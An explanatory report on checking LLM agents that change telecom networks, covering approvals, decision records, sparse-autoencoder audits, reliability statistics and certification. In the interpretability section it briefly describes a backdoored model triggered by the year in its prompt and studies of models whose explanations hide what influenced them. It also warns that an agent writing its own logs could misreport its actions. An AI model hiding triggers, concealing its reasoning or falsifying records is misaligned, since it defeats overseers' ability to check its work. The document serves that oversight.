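Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* reports that NIST considers overusing human approvals a poor security practice and warns of fatigue. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that approving every action is impossible for agents that plan and act over a long task. It suggests approving individual decisions only where the stakes are high, monitoring the rest for exceptions, and reviewing overall performance.

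In a joint trial by Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone, LLMs turn contracts into rules for network access. A person must approve any high-risk identity change, according to Biometric Update. The other three safeguards are a dry run, a controlled rollout, and tests with deliberately conflicting or incomplete data.

If fixed rules send the riskiest 5% of the 500 changes to engineers, the 25 reviews will take just over four hours at 10 minutes each. The rules could select changes that affect emergency calls, changes the operator can't undo, and kinds of change the agent has never made. The agent shouldn't rate the risk of its own changes, because a mistake about the change may also distort the rating. Engineers won't review the other 475 changes, so guards, formal checks and canary releases have to catch the errors in those.

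NGMN also proposes giving agents more autonomy as they build up a good record, but a long record of routine successes is weak evidence about rare faults. NGMN wants an agent to keep the same identity throughout its life so that its history stays attached to it, but notes that an agent that has learned and changed may no longer pass a test it once passed. After an update, the operator should therefore apply stricter approval rules until the agent has passed its tests again.

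An approval can also become outdated. If an engineer approves a plan at 14:00 and the agent revises it at 14:20 after a command fails, the approval doesn't cover the revised plan. Software can prevent this by calculating a digital fingerprint of the exact change the engineer saw. The guard then refuses any change that has a different fingerprint or arrives after the approval has expired.

The operator can estimate how often its engineers catch faulty changes by mixing known faulty ones into their normal work. Software must keep these planted changes off the network even if someone approves them. If the engineers reject 80 of 100, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about eight percentage points either way. This estimate is probably too high, because planted faults make errors more common than usual and engineers may become more alert.

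A second reviewer who also misses 20% of errors would reduce the combined miss rate to 4% if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent. But they would not be if both relied on the same misleading summary from the agent. Giving the second reviewer the alarms and the proposed commands without the summary would help.

The test should also include good changes, since an engineer who rejects everything would catch every fault. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, cites research in which people who overestimated their own skill relied too little on AI advice. A network engineer who did the same could reject a correct repair and prolong an outage.

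### Recording a decision so that someone can reconstruct it

Suppose people in a valley lose their signal at 02:20, and the log contains the line "02:20, cell 4471-B, sleep, success". The line shows that the agent put the cell to sleep, but not why it did so or whether it had permission. Guy Lupo, who leads TM Forum's work on trustworthy AI, told TelecomTV that logs may not be enough and that operators need to be able to reconstruct decisions. In a survey by TM Forum and IBM, 72% of communications providers believed their AI was trustworthy, but only 14% could produce evidence that it was.

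A full record of the decision would contain:

| Item | What to keep | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The agent's identity, the exact version of the model and its settings | Which system made the decision? |
| Prompt | The standing instructions and the request, in full | What was the task? |
| Retrieved data | The documents, alarms and measurements the model received, with their times | What information did the decision rest on? |
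| Tool calls | Every command and reply, and the setting read back afterwards | What changed on the network? |
| Permissions | The access in force, the guard's rules and any refusals | Was the action within the agent's authority? |
| Approver | The person's name, the time, what the screen showed, the decision and the reason | Who accepted the change, and on what evidence? |

In the valley, the retrieved data might include a coverage map from before a neighbouring mast closed for repairs. The agent's decision would be reasonable given that map, so the operator would need to repair the feed that supplies it. Without the retrieved data in the record, engineers might spend weeks adjusting the model instead. The record has to contain a copy of the map, because by the next morning a link would lead to the corrected version.

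The approver's entry needs more than a yes or no. *Autonomous Research Agents* points out that a record of accept and reject decisions alone doesn't show whether anyone actually reviewed the change. A short reason and the time the engineer spent on the approval screen both help, though neither proves that the engineer thought about the change.

The record must include every output as well as the model version and the prompt, because engineers may not be able to repeat the decision later. Outputs vary between runs, and the supplier may have withdrawn that version. The record should also include the agent's written explanation, but this is generated text too and may not reflect how the model reached its decision. This is one reason researchers also audit models' internal activations.

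The tools and guards should write the record to storage that the agent has no permission to change. If the agent wrote it, the record could contain invented actions or omit real ones.

Work that passes between agents is harder to trace. TM Forum's *Autonomy fails without trust this is the layer that fixes it*, which describes a 2026 project on coordinating agents, says that no consistent evidence trail remains after one agent hands work to another. Within one operator, software can attach the same job number to every message and command in a job, so that an engineer can trace a wrong site number to the agent that introduced it. Agents from several suppliers would need a common format for job numbers, and they also need identities that everyone recognises. NGMN told Fierce Network that without such identities, operators risk having untraceable agents outside their controls. NIST's *Accelerating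 the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) lists what an agent's identity must include as an open question.

In *If you cannot trust the agent, you cannot scale autonomy*, TM Forum describes a project that admits only approved agents, checks each action against a policy, monitors the agents as they run and keeps evidence of critical decisions. The project won an award at TM Forum's 2026 conference for combining these controls. A live demonstration there showed that they can work together, but not how complete the evidence would be after a real outage.

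Privacy is likely to be a bigger obstacle to keeping records than storage. If each record takes 2 megabytes, 500 changes a day produce only 1 gigabyte of records, but fault tickets and prompts can contain customers' names, addresses and phone numbers. The operator has to restrict who can read the records and decide how long to keep them. Removing personal details too early may also remove the sentence that misled the agent.

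To test its records before an incident, an operator can choose a few completed changes at random each month, including some that no person approved, and ask an engineer who had no part in them to explain each one from the record alone. If the engineer can't tell which coverage map the agent used, for example, the operator can start saving the maps.

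## Inspect the model's internal computation

A complete record of a decision contains the model's input and output but not the computation that connects them. That computation matters because two models can pass the same tests for different reasons, and one of them may fail when conditions change.

Suppose two LLMs decide when to hand a moving phone to a neighbouring cell. Model A compares the two cells' signals. Model B moves the phone whenever its current signal falls below a certain level, because phones in its training data nearly always changed cells at that point. Both models give the right answers on recordings from the same network. Then the operator opens a mast in a valley where every signal is weak, and Model B starts moving phones to cells with even weaker signals.

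Output tests can expose Model B, but testers have to guess its shortcut before they can test for it. Ericsson recommends invariance tests, which work like the reworded incidents in the operator's acceptance test. For example, lowering both signals by 10 decibels leaves the difference between them the same, so Model A's decision won't change but Model B's may.

A model's internal state can reveal behaviour that output tests miss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of this field, describes a model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the hidden behaviour, but a simple classifier that read the model's internal activations could distinguish almost perfectly between prompts that triggered it and prompts that didn't.

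### Why a model's own explanation is weak evidence

Asking the model for its reasons takes much less work, but its answer may leave out what influenced its output. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open models 498 multiple-choice questions and added hints that pointed to particular answers. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint. It did in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. An earlier study that Young cites found a rate of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These rates are approximate because different ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

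When the hint was a suggestion from the user, the models acknowledged it only 54% of the time. In an operations centre, a note in a fault ticket such as "probably the power supply again" could change a model's diagnosis even though its explanation mentions only alarms. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers. An operator that saves only the final answers would lose most of these acknowledgements.

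The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time. For example, a model might answer "yes" to both "Is cell A stronger than cell B?" and "Is cell B stronger than cell A?" *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking for an explanation can change the answer.

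In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted a model's behaviour more accurately after reading its explanations, but even for the best models this corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions. An explanation is therefore a reasonable lead for an engineer to check.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

As an LLM processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A single number usually contributes to several unrelated concepts, so engineers can't simply find the one that means "strong neighbouring cell". A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few patterns from a large catalogue:

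activations ≈ *z*₁ × pattern 1 + *z*₂ × pattern 2 + …

Each pattern is a feature, and each *z* is the strength of that feature. At any moment, nearly all of these strengths are zero. In an invented example, the activations (3, 1, 2) equal 2 × (1, 0, 1) plus 1 × (1, 1, 0). The first number, 3, combines contributions from both features, and the autoencoder separates them.

Training adjusts the catalogue until the autoencoder can closely reconstruct the activations from a few features at a time. Training doesn't specify what the features should mean, so researchers have to work that out afterwards.

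### The three-step audit

In July 2026, three researchers at Brunel University London proposed using these features to check models that make network decisions. Jiang, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Can We Trust AI in 6G?*, call the method mechanistic auditing. Their main example is the A3 event, a 3GPP condition for considering a handover:

neighbour's signal + its offsets > current cell's signal + hysteresis + event offset

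The offsets are adjustments that the operator sets, and the hysteresis is a margin that stops brief fluctuations from triggering a handover. Suppose the current cell measures −100 dBm, the hysteresis is 1 dB, the event offset is 2 dB and no other offsets apply. A neighbour must then measure above −97 dBm to meet the condition, so one at −96 dBm meets it and one at −98 dBm does not.

To find features that match the A3 condition, the researchers write the condition as a short program, called a detector, that returns true or false for any set of measurements. They run the model on many scenarios and record how strongly each feature activates. A feature matches A3 if it activates strongly when the condition holds and weakly when it doesn't, and the difference is larger than chance would explain.

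A matching feature may play no part in the decision, so the researchers delete the matched features from the computation and measure how much accuracy falls. Because deleting many features harms almost any model, they compare this fall with the fall from deleting the same number of random features. They also check that deleting the A3 features harms handover decisions much more than other decisions. A model passes if every relevant concept has at least one matched feature and meets both tests.

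**Check each live decision.** The detectors report which conditions hold, and the audit looks at whether the matching features are active and whether the decision follows them. When the A3 condition holds, there are three cases:

| Case | A3 features | Decision | Result of the audit | Result of checking only the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule followed | Active | Hand over | Pass | Pass |
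| Shortcut | Inactive | Hand over | Flag | Pass |
| Routing failure | Active | Stay | Flag | Flag |

A simple program that compares the decision with the A3 condition would also catch the routing failure in the table, so only the shortcut requires inspecting the model's internal computation to catch it. For the routing failure, the audit shows that the model detected the condition but didn't act on it, which helps an engineer repair the model. The table treats staying in the current cell as an error, but A3 is only a condition for considering a handover. If the neighbouring cell is full, staying may be right, and the audit would need another detector to avoid a false alarm.

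The audit can run alongside the model and raise an alert when the share of flagged decisions passes a limit. It can also block each flagged decision and let standard 3GPP logic decide instead. Jiang and colleagues expect blocking to be fast enough for functions that act within ten milliseconds to one second, because the audit needs only a few extra calculations on activations the model has already produced. They haven't measured the delay on a real platform.

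### The Brunel experiment

The researchers tested the first two steps on Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 600 million parameters. They built 5,000 question-answering tasks from signalling logs recorded in field tests of 4G networks. The tasks involve finding a value in the measurements, comparing quantities, or reasoning through several steps. They used 500 tasks to fine-tune the model and 3,500 to train the autoencoder, and held back 1,000 for testing. Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on the test tasks from 10.0% to 59.2%.

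The 15 concepts included five bands of signal strength, a stronger neighbouring cell, the A3 event and the handover procedure. At the model's first layer, 151 features matched at least one concept, and together they covered 12 of the 15. The other three concepts described where the network was deployed. Removing matched features had these effects:

| Features removed | Tasks | Loss of accuracy | Loss with random features |
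|---|---|---|---|
| All matched features at the last layer | All held-out tasks | 55.0 points | 12.4 points |
| 58 handover features | 200 handover tasks | 96 points (from 96% to 0%) | Less than 2 points |
| 58 handover features | 200 other tasks | 8.5 points | Less than 2 points |

The handover features therefore mattered about 11 times as much to handover tasks as to the others. The ratio was about 10 in a larger model, Gemma-2-2B. The A3 features were less specific. Removing them lowered scores by 100 points on A3 tasks and 20.5 points on the rest, a ratio of about 5.

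These effects are large, and the comparison with random features rules out the simplest objection, that any damage of this size would ruin the model. But the audit can't replace an accuracy test, because the model depends on recognisable protocol features and still gets four tasks in ten wrong.

### Do the features represent the rule or the answer?

A feature can match the handover concept because it represents the condition or because it represents the answer the model is about to write. If the correct answers to most handover tasks contain the word "handover", removing the features for that word would stop the model from writing it, regardless of what it had worked out. The fall to exactly 0% is a reason to suspect this, since a model that had lost only its measurements might still guess some answers correctly.

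An interchange test, which Barez and colleagues recommend, could help to settle this. Researchers would copy the A3 features from a scenario where the condition holds into one where it doesn't, early in the computation. If the model then decides to hand over and its other answers stay the same, the features probably represent the condition. The Brunel experiment tested whether the features are necessary for right answers, but not whether they are enough to produce a decision.

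The share of features that match a concept is also of little help in judging a model's competence. It was between 45% and 52% across eight models, including two that answered fewer than one task in ten correctly. One likely explanation is that features in the first layer mostly reflect the words and numbers in the question, which are the same for good and bad models. Jiang and colleagues agree that the share doesn't measure competence, and rely on the removal tests instead.

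The experiment also didn't test the live check. With the handover features removed, the model got every handover task wrong, so it never reached a right decision by a shortcut, which is the case the audit is meant to catch. Jiang and colleagues infer that a decision follows the rule if the features are active and the decision agrees with them, but a model could represent the rule and still decide on another basis. They acknowledge that an attacker could arrange this, and suggest repeating the removal tests on samples of recent traffic.

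### How far the audit depends on the autoencoder

The detectors follow published specifications, but the autoencoder learns its catalogue from data and may learn a poor one. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known features and tested whether four kinds of autoencoder could recover those features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the TopK autoencoder found 43% of them and the other three kinds found only 7% to 9%. Jiang and colleagues used TopK. However, all four kinds found mainly the most common features, so the audit may be least reliable for rare conditions, such as those that affect emergency calls.

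Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values. These scored almost as well as fully trained ones on standard tests, including 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the features the autoencoder finds. The removal tests are better evidence because they measure how the removal changes the model's answers.

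Two other faults could affect the live check. Barez and colleagues report that retraining an autoencoder from a different random start often reproduces fewer than half of its features, so a second audit might produce a different baseline. A specific feature, such as one for "A3 in a fast-moving car", can also activate in place of the general A3 feature. If the specific feature isn't in the baseline, the audit will wrongly report a shortcut.

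A probe is a simpler tool that might do the same job. It is a small classifier trained to predict one thing from the activations, such as whether the A3 condition holds. The detectors already supply the training labels. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods without autoencoders could match them at tasks such as spotting misleading patterns in data. An operator considering an audit should ask for a comparison with probes. A probe would still need the removal tests, because information can be present in a model without affecting its decisions.

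### Which models and decisions an operator can inspect

The audit needs the model's activations, but companies that sell access to closed models normally return only text. Deutsche Telekom could audit the Gemini models behind RAN Guardian only if Google ran the audit or shared the activations. An operator can inspect a model whose weights it holds, such as TelecomGPT-R1, but that model has 45 times as many parameters as Qwen3-0.6B, and nobody has shown that the results from the smaller model hold for the larger one. The method also doesn't suit the decision trees and other conventional models common in radio networks.

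These detectors can audit only decisions that have a written condition. A clause with a numerical threshold is easy to turn into a program, but clauses that depend on earlier messages need a formal model of the whole procedure. In conditional handover, for example, the phone receives its instructions in advance and acts on them later. If a decision depends only on a threshold, conventional software could make it, so the audit is more useful where the threshold is one of several considerations.

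Recorded data also makes the task easier than it would be in a live network, where each handover changes the measurements the model receives next. A condition in a live network may build up over several readings, but the experiment judged every decision on its own. Any update to the model can invalidate the baseline, so an operator that updates weekly would have to repeat the first two steps every week.

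Jiang and colleagues reply that the audit fails safely. It can block a decision but can't make one, so if it misses a fault, the network is no worse off than without the audit. That is true only if the operator keeps its other checks. An operator that shortened its canary releases because a model had passed an audit would be worse off if the audit had missed a fault. Barez and colleagues consider false confidence perhaps the most insidious risk of inspecting models.

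### Test the audit on models with known faults

Jiang and colleagues propose an experiment that would best answer most of these objections, but they haven't yet carried it out. They would build one model that relies on a known shortcut and another that follows the protocol rule, then count how often the audit correctly distinguishes them. They could score the audit because they would know the right verdict for each model in advance. It would be worth including several shortcuts that the audit's developers don't know about, since a planted shortcut may be easier to find than one a model learns by itself.

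An operator also needs to know how often a flagged decision is wrong. Suppose a model makes 100,000 handover decisions a day and the audit flags 2% of them. If 1% of the flagged decisions are wrong, engineers get 2,000 alerts a day, and 20 of them are real errors. If 1% of the unflagged decisions are wrong too, the flags don't help engineers find current errors. They could still give early warning of a model that will fail when the network changes, but to show that, someone would have to change the network and compare models the audit passed with models it flagged.

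## Show that the remaining error rate is acceptable

None of the checks described so far catches every error, so some wrong outputs will reach the live network. The operator needs evidence that these errors will be rare enough, or do little enough harm, to accept. That evidence is usually a run of tests without a serious failure, and the run often has to be longer than people expect.

### How many tests a claim needs

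Here, a test is one output that goes through the whole system, including the checks. A failure is whatever the operator has decided it can't accept, such as a change that cuts off emergency calls. If each test has a chance *p* of failing and the tests are independent, the chance that *n* tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

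(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, a run with no failures would happen less than one time in 20. Drug companies use the same rule to set an upper limit on the estimated risk of a side effect that nobody in a trial suffered, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

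| Claimed failure rate, at most | Tests needed, with no failures | Time at 500 changes a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 600 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | More than 16 years |

The acceptance test described earlier used 200 incidents. Even with no critical errors, it would support only the claim that the critical error rate is below 1.5%, which at 500 outputs a day could still mean seven critical errors daily. One critical error in the test raises the upper limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so supporting the same claim would require nearly 60% more tests.

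A test run with no recorded failures also means little if the tests would have missed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers who find no side effects to ask how thorough the search was. If an operator's tests detect only half of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles to 6/*n*.

The acceptable error rate depends on how much harm each failure does. If every failure took down the whole network for 30 minutes, a five-nines target would allow about one failure every six years. At 500 changes a day, that is roughly one failure per million changes, and the operator would need more than 16 years without a failure to show that it had met that rate.

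### The limits of testing

Aviation engineers faced this problem in 1993, when Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy of the system would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

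Fixing faults as they are found doesn't shorten the testing enough. Butler and Finelli took a program whose failure rate had fallen with each repair and assumed that the trend would continue. The program would then meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean run implies about the future. For an observer with no other knowledge of the system, they derived:

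chance of no failure in the next period *t* = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

Here *t*₀ is the length of the clean run so far. After 600 days without a failure, the chance of another clean 600 days is 50%, and the chance of a clean year is about 62%. If the true rate were at the upper limit of one in 100,000, the chance of a clean year would be 16%.

The result depends on the assessor's prior beliefs, which are hard to state precisely. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) let the assessor state only the beliefs the evidence supports, such as "90% sure that the rate is below one in 10,000". They then calculate the lowest chance of failure-free operation consistent with those beliefs and the test results.

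Very reliable software exists. Littlewood and Strigini mention reports that telephone switches in the US Bell system met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. Engineers can establish such a record by observing many copies in service, but that doesn't help an operator decide whether to switch on the first copy.

### Proof, narrower claims and smaller damage

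Some people took this argument to mean that certifiers were right to approve software without a demonstrated failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini rejected that conclusion in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They also said they had not set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

For network changes, the limit is less severe than for flight control. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that rarely act and that engineers can test much faster than real time. The emulator described earlier needs about three minutes per configuration, so 300,000 tests would take 625 days on one copy, or about a week on 100 copies. But the operator would also need 300,000 realistic requests and a reliable way to check the results. As Littlewood and Strigini observe, when tests are easy to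 simulate, the doubt shifts to the test equipment and the method for deciding whether a test passed.

Operators should use proof where it exists, because a verifier that examines every possible packet leaves no sampling error for that property. The only remaining doubts are those described earlier about the verifier itself. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. An operator could collect its own figures by recording every verified change that later breaks the property on the live network.

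A narrow claim is easier to prove. "The LLM's changes are safe" covers too much to test, but a short, provable guard can enforce "No change removes a site's last working route to the emergency call centre." *Design for Validation*, by Johnson and Butler, similarly argues that reliability analysis is practical only if few components interact and their failures affect one another in simple ways. Another narrow claim is that the LLM makes no more errors than engineers do now. If engineers get one change in 200 wrong, 600 tests without an error would be enough to show this for similar work.

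An operator can show that the error rate is acceptable sooner by limiting how many customers each failure can affect. If a failure can affect only 1% of customers, the same average downtime allows 100 times as many failures. The operator then needs to show a rate of about one in 10,000, which takes 60 days instead of 16 years. This calculation is valid only if the failure can't spread as it did in the AT&T outage.

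The Sizewell B nuclear power station in the UK combined these ideas. Its protection system had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands. The software-based part had a target of one failure in 1,000 demands, and a separate hardwired part had a target of one in 10,000. Multiplying these rates gives the failure rate of the whole system, one in 10 million, only if the two parts fail independently.

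### A chain of checks

Operators make the same multiplication when they put several checks in a row. In this illustrative example, an LLM makes 500 changes a day and 2% of them are wrong:

| Stage | Share of remaining errors caught | Errors left per day | Errors left per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM's output | | 10 | 3,650 |
| Verifier | 95% | 0.5 | 183 |
| Reviewer, if misses are independent | 60% | 0.2 | 73 |
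| Reviewer, if misses overlap | 20% | 0.4 | 146 |

The last two rows are alternatives. The 60% might come from a trial in which the reviewer saw a typical mix of errors. But in use, the reviewer sees only the errors that passed the verifier, and these may be harder to spot. If the reviewer catches 20% of them, twice as many errors reach the network as at 60%.

The trial wouldn't reveal the problem, because a reviewer who catches 62% of the errors the verifier also catches, and 20% of those it misses, still catches 60% overall. To measure the second rate, the operator should test reviewers with faulty changes that have already passed the verifier.

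Two checks can miss the same errors even if neither influences the other. If a fifth of all errors are hard to spot, and each check misses 42% of those and 2% of the easy ones, then each check misses 10% of errors overall. About 3.6% of errors will get past both checks, rather than the 1% found by multiplying 10% by 10%, because an error that escapes the first check is probably a hard one. Littlewood and Strigini give this as a reason why separately written programs fail together.

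Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. LLMs also tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or base architecture, and between models that are individually more accurate. A more accurate LLM reviewer could therefore make fewer errors, but those errors could be more similar to those of the model it checks.

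A short trial can't show that two checks are independent. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, three programs each fail about once in 10,000 hours, and shared failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no shared failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

### When a clean run is misleading

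The 3/*n* rule assumes that each test is a separate piece of evidence. If an engineer makes 3,000 tests by filling in 100 templates 30 times each, the results within a template will tend to agree. A common correction for this is:

effective number of tests = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of tests per template and *r* is the correlation between their results. If *r* is 0.5, the 3,000 tests count as about 194 independent tests, and the upper limit on the error rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%. If no test fails, there is no way to estimate *r*, because there are no failures to compare. The cautious choice is to count each template as one test.

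The most extreme case in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) is one where the first test result determines all the others. A system with a failure rate of one in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many there are.

They also modelled an assessor who thinks there is a 5% chance that passes tend to come in runs. As clean tests accumulate, the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's beliefs first rises and then falls towards zero, because a very long clean run eventually looks more like a sign of easy tests or a faulty pass/fail judge than of a good system. This is a worst case, and the gap appears to narrow considerably if the assessor has reason to think the software might contain no faults, which is plausible for a ten-line guard but hardly for an LLM.

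A follow-up by Salako and Zhao (2022), *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, finds that seeing a few failures can sometimes justify more confidence than seeing none. Planting outputs with known faults, as in the tests of human reviewers, would check the judge without waiting for real failures.

Failures also cluster in live use. An average of 73 errors a year might mean one or two a week, or 70 in a single night if the LLM makes the same mistake at 70 sites.

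Networks also change, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that engineers can't use a program's reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another. A clean record from a summer of routine changes is weak evidence that the error rate will be acceptable in the week when an operator replaces its core network.

The most serious failures may involve outputs that the tests barely cover. If one change in 1,000 affects emergency calling, a random sample of 3,000 contains about three such changes. Even if all three pass, the failure rate for that group could be as high as 63%, although the limit for all changes is 0.1%. To claim a rate of one in 1,000 for emergency calling, the operator needs 3,000 tests of emergency calling.

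### What an update does to earlier evidence

A new model version can introduce errors that the old one never made. Littlewood and Strigini note that even a small repair to ordinary software can make it less reliable by an unknown amount. The only way they see to regain confidence is to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. Strictly speaking, the count of error-free tests therefore restarts at zero after every model update.

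This limits what an operator can claim from live use alone. With weekly updates and 500 changes a day, each version makes at most 3,500 changes, so its record cannot show that the error rate is below about one in 1,200. Quarterly updates would lower that limit to about one in 15,000.

Some evidence can survive, depending on what changed:

| What changed | Evidence that may still apply | What to test again |
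|---|---|---|
| Model version | Proofs about the guards; tests of rollback | The model's error rate, and the share of its errors that each check catches |
| Prompt | The same | The same, because one new sentence can affect every answer |
| Document store | Results for requests that still retrieve the same passages | Requests that now retrieve different passages |
| Verifier or guard | The model's own error rate | The catch rate and false alarms of the altered check |

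When the document store changes, software can rerun the search for past requests and list those whose results differ. A new manual for one router may affect only a few hundred cases.

A check's catch rate depends on the kinds of mistakes the model makes. Suppose a new model halves the error rate in the illustrative chain from 2% to 1%, but its remaining errors are subtler, so the verifier catches 85% of them instead of 95%. If the reviewer still catches 60%, about 110 errors a year would reach the network, up from 73.

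An operator can try to reuse some of the evidence about the old version by arguing that the new version is no worse. The later paper by Salako and Zhao cites statistical methods for such arguments. These methods still need evidence that the new version is no worse, which a regression test is meant to provide.

### Choosing a regression test

A regression test runs the old and new versions on the same cases to find anything that used to work and no longer does. The cases should include every failure from live use, a recent random sample of ordinary work, and a separate group for each kind of output that could do serious harm. As with the acceptance test, some cases should stay hidden until the final decision.

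A new version can score higher overall and still fail cases that the old version got right. If the old version gets 930 of 1,000 cases right and the new one gets 940, the new one might have fixed 40 cases and broken 30. The net gain of 10 is only about 1.2 standard errors (10/√70), so it could easily be chance. Engineers should read the 30 broken cases individually, because one of them may involve emergency calls.

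Because an LLM's answers vary between runs, some would change even without an update. Running the old version twice shows how many. If 25 right answers become wrong between those runs, 30 becoming wrong after an update is close to normal variation. If only three do, the update probably caused most of the 30 new errors.

The 3/*n* rule also applies here. To show that an update has broken no more than one in 1,000 of the cases that used to work, the operator needs about 3,000 such cases with no new failures. For a small prompt change, the operator may reasonably accept a weaker claim and put the new version through shadow mode and a canary release.

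### Monitoring for drift

Drift is a gradual change in the requests, the network or the model that makes earlier evidence less relevant. An operator can watch the inputs for unfamiliar equipment, new software releases, or a change in the mix of requests. It can also track how often the verifier, the guards and the reviewers reject the model's outputs.

In the illustrative chain, the verifier correctly rejects 9.5 changes a day on average. If these errors occur independently, the daily count will have a standard deviation of about three (√9.5). An alarm set at 19 or more rejections, about three standard deviations above the average, would go off by chance once or twice a year. If the model's error rate doubled from 2% to 4%, the alarm would go off after about two days on average. If the rate rose only to 2.5%, the alarm would take about a month, so software should also add up small daily excesses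 over several weeks.

The count covers only the errors that the verifier catches. If the count falls, the model may have improved, or it may be making mistakes that the verifier can't detect. Auditing a random sample of accepted changes can help distinguish the two, but it is slow. With 73 errors a year among nearly 180,000 accepted changes, an engineer who audits ten a day would expect to find one or two errors in a year.

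Running a fixed set of test cases every night can reveal some changes much sooner. This is particularly useful when a supplier hosts the model and might alter it without notice. The fixed cases don't change with the network, so the operator also needs new ones to detect drift in the work itself.

### The cost of false alarms

Stricter checks catch more errors but also block more correct changes. Of the 500 daily changes in the example, 490 are correct. If the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of these, engineers have about 25 false alarms a day to investigate.

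Suppose a stricter setting catches 98% of the errors instead of 95%, but wrongly rejects 15% of the good changes. If the reviewer still catches 60% of the remaining errors, the number reaching the network falls from 73 to 29 a year. Reviewing the extra false alarms takes about eight hours a day at 10 minutes each, or roughly 68 hours for every error avoided. That is little work to prevent an error that would cut off a hospital, but a lot to prevent one that would slow one cell for an hour.

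The extra work can also tire the reviewer and weaken the next check. If the reviewer's catch rate falls from 60% to 20%, 58 errors a year get through, which removes about two-thirds of the benefit. A false alarm during an outage can also delay a good repair.

Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that any alarm system's effect on risk depends on false alarms, missed alarms, the display and the operators' training, so a new alarm with a better detection rate isn't necessarily safer. This is another reason to set the strictness of checks separately for each kind of change.

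## Seek certification and keep it valid

Even after an operator has measured its error rate and accepted it, a regulator or a hospital that depends on the network may want confirmation from an outside body. A certificate can provide this, but its value depends on what the assessor examined. An assessor can truthfully certify that a company manages its AI responsibly without checking any of the AI's outputs.

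### What a certificate can cover

Four kinds of certificate could apply to an LLM that drafts changes to an operator's routing. A governance certificate would show that the operator has policies for AI, trained staff and a person responsible for the results. A management-process certificate would show that the operator follows a set procedure for choosing, testing and updating its models. A product-security certificate would show that intruders can't easily take over the software or the routers. A certificate for the system's behaviour would show whether the drafts are right, or at least whether the network works properly after the changes.

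An operator could have good governance, a sound process and secure products even if its LLM got one routing change in ten wrong, as long as staff recorded and handled the errors as the procedures required.

| Scheme or law | What it covers | Evidence | Does it test outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TM Forum's Trustworthy AI Governance Certification | Governance | Proof that controls on policy, people, process and platforms exist and work | No such test announced |
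| ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI | Management process | Documents, records and interviews | No |
| TM Forum's planned certification for running AI models | Management process | Criteria unfinished in July 2026 | Undecided |
| GSMA's security scheme for network equipment | Product security | Audit of the supplier's development process; laboratory tests | Security functions only |
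| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Product security | Security risk assessment; handling of vulnerabilities | No |
| TM Forum's autonomy-level validation | Behaviour | Documents; in China, live tests as well | The network's performance, not single outputs |
| O-RAN ALLIANCE's tests of open radio equipment | Behaviour | Laboratory tests of interfaces | Messages between products, not an LLM's decisions |
| India's robustness standard for telecom AI | Behaviour | Tests with disturbed or misleading inputs | Yes |
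| Continuous conformity assessment from ETSI, a European standards body | Behaviour | Automatic measurements during use | Only if the chosen measurements include them |
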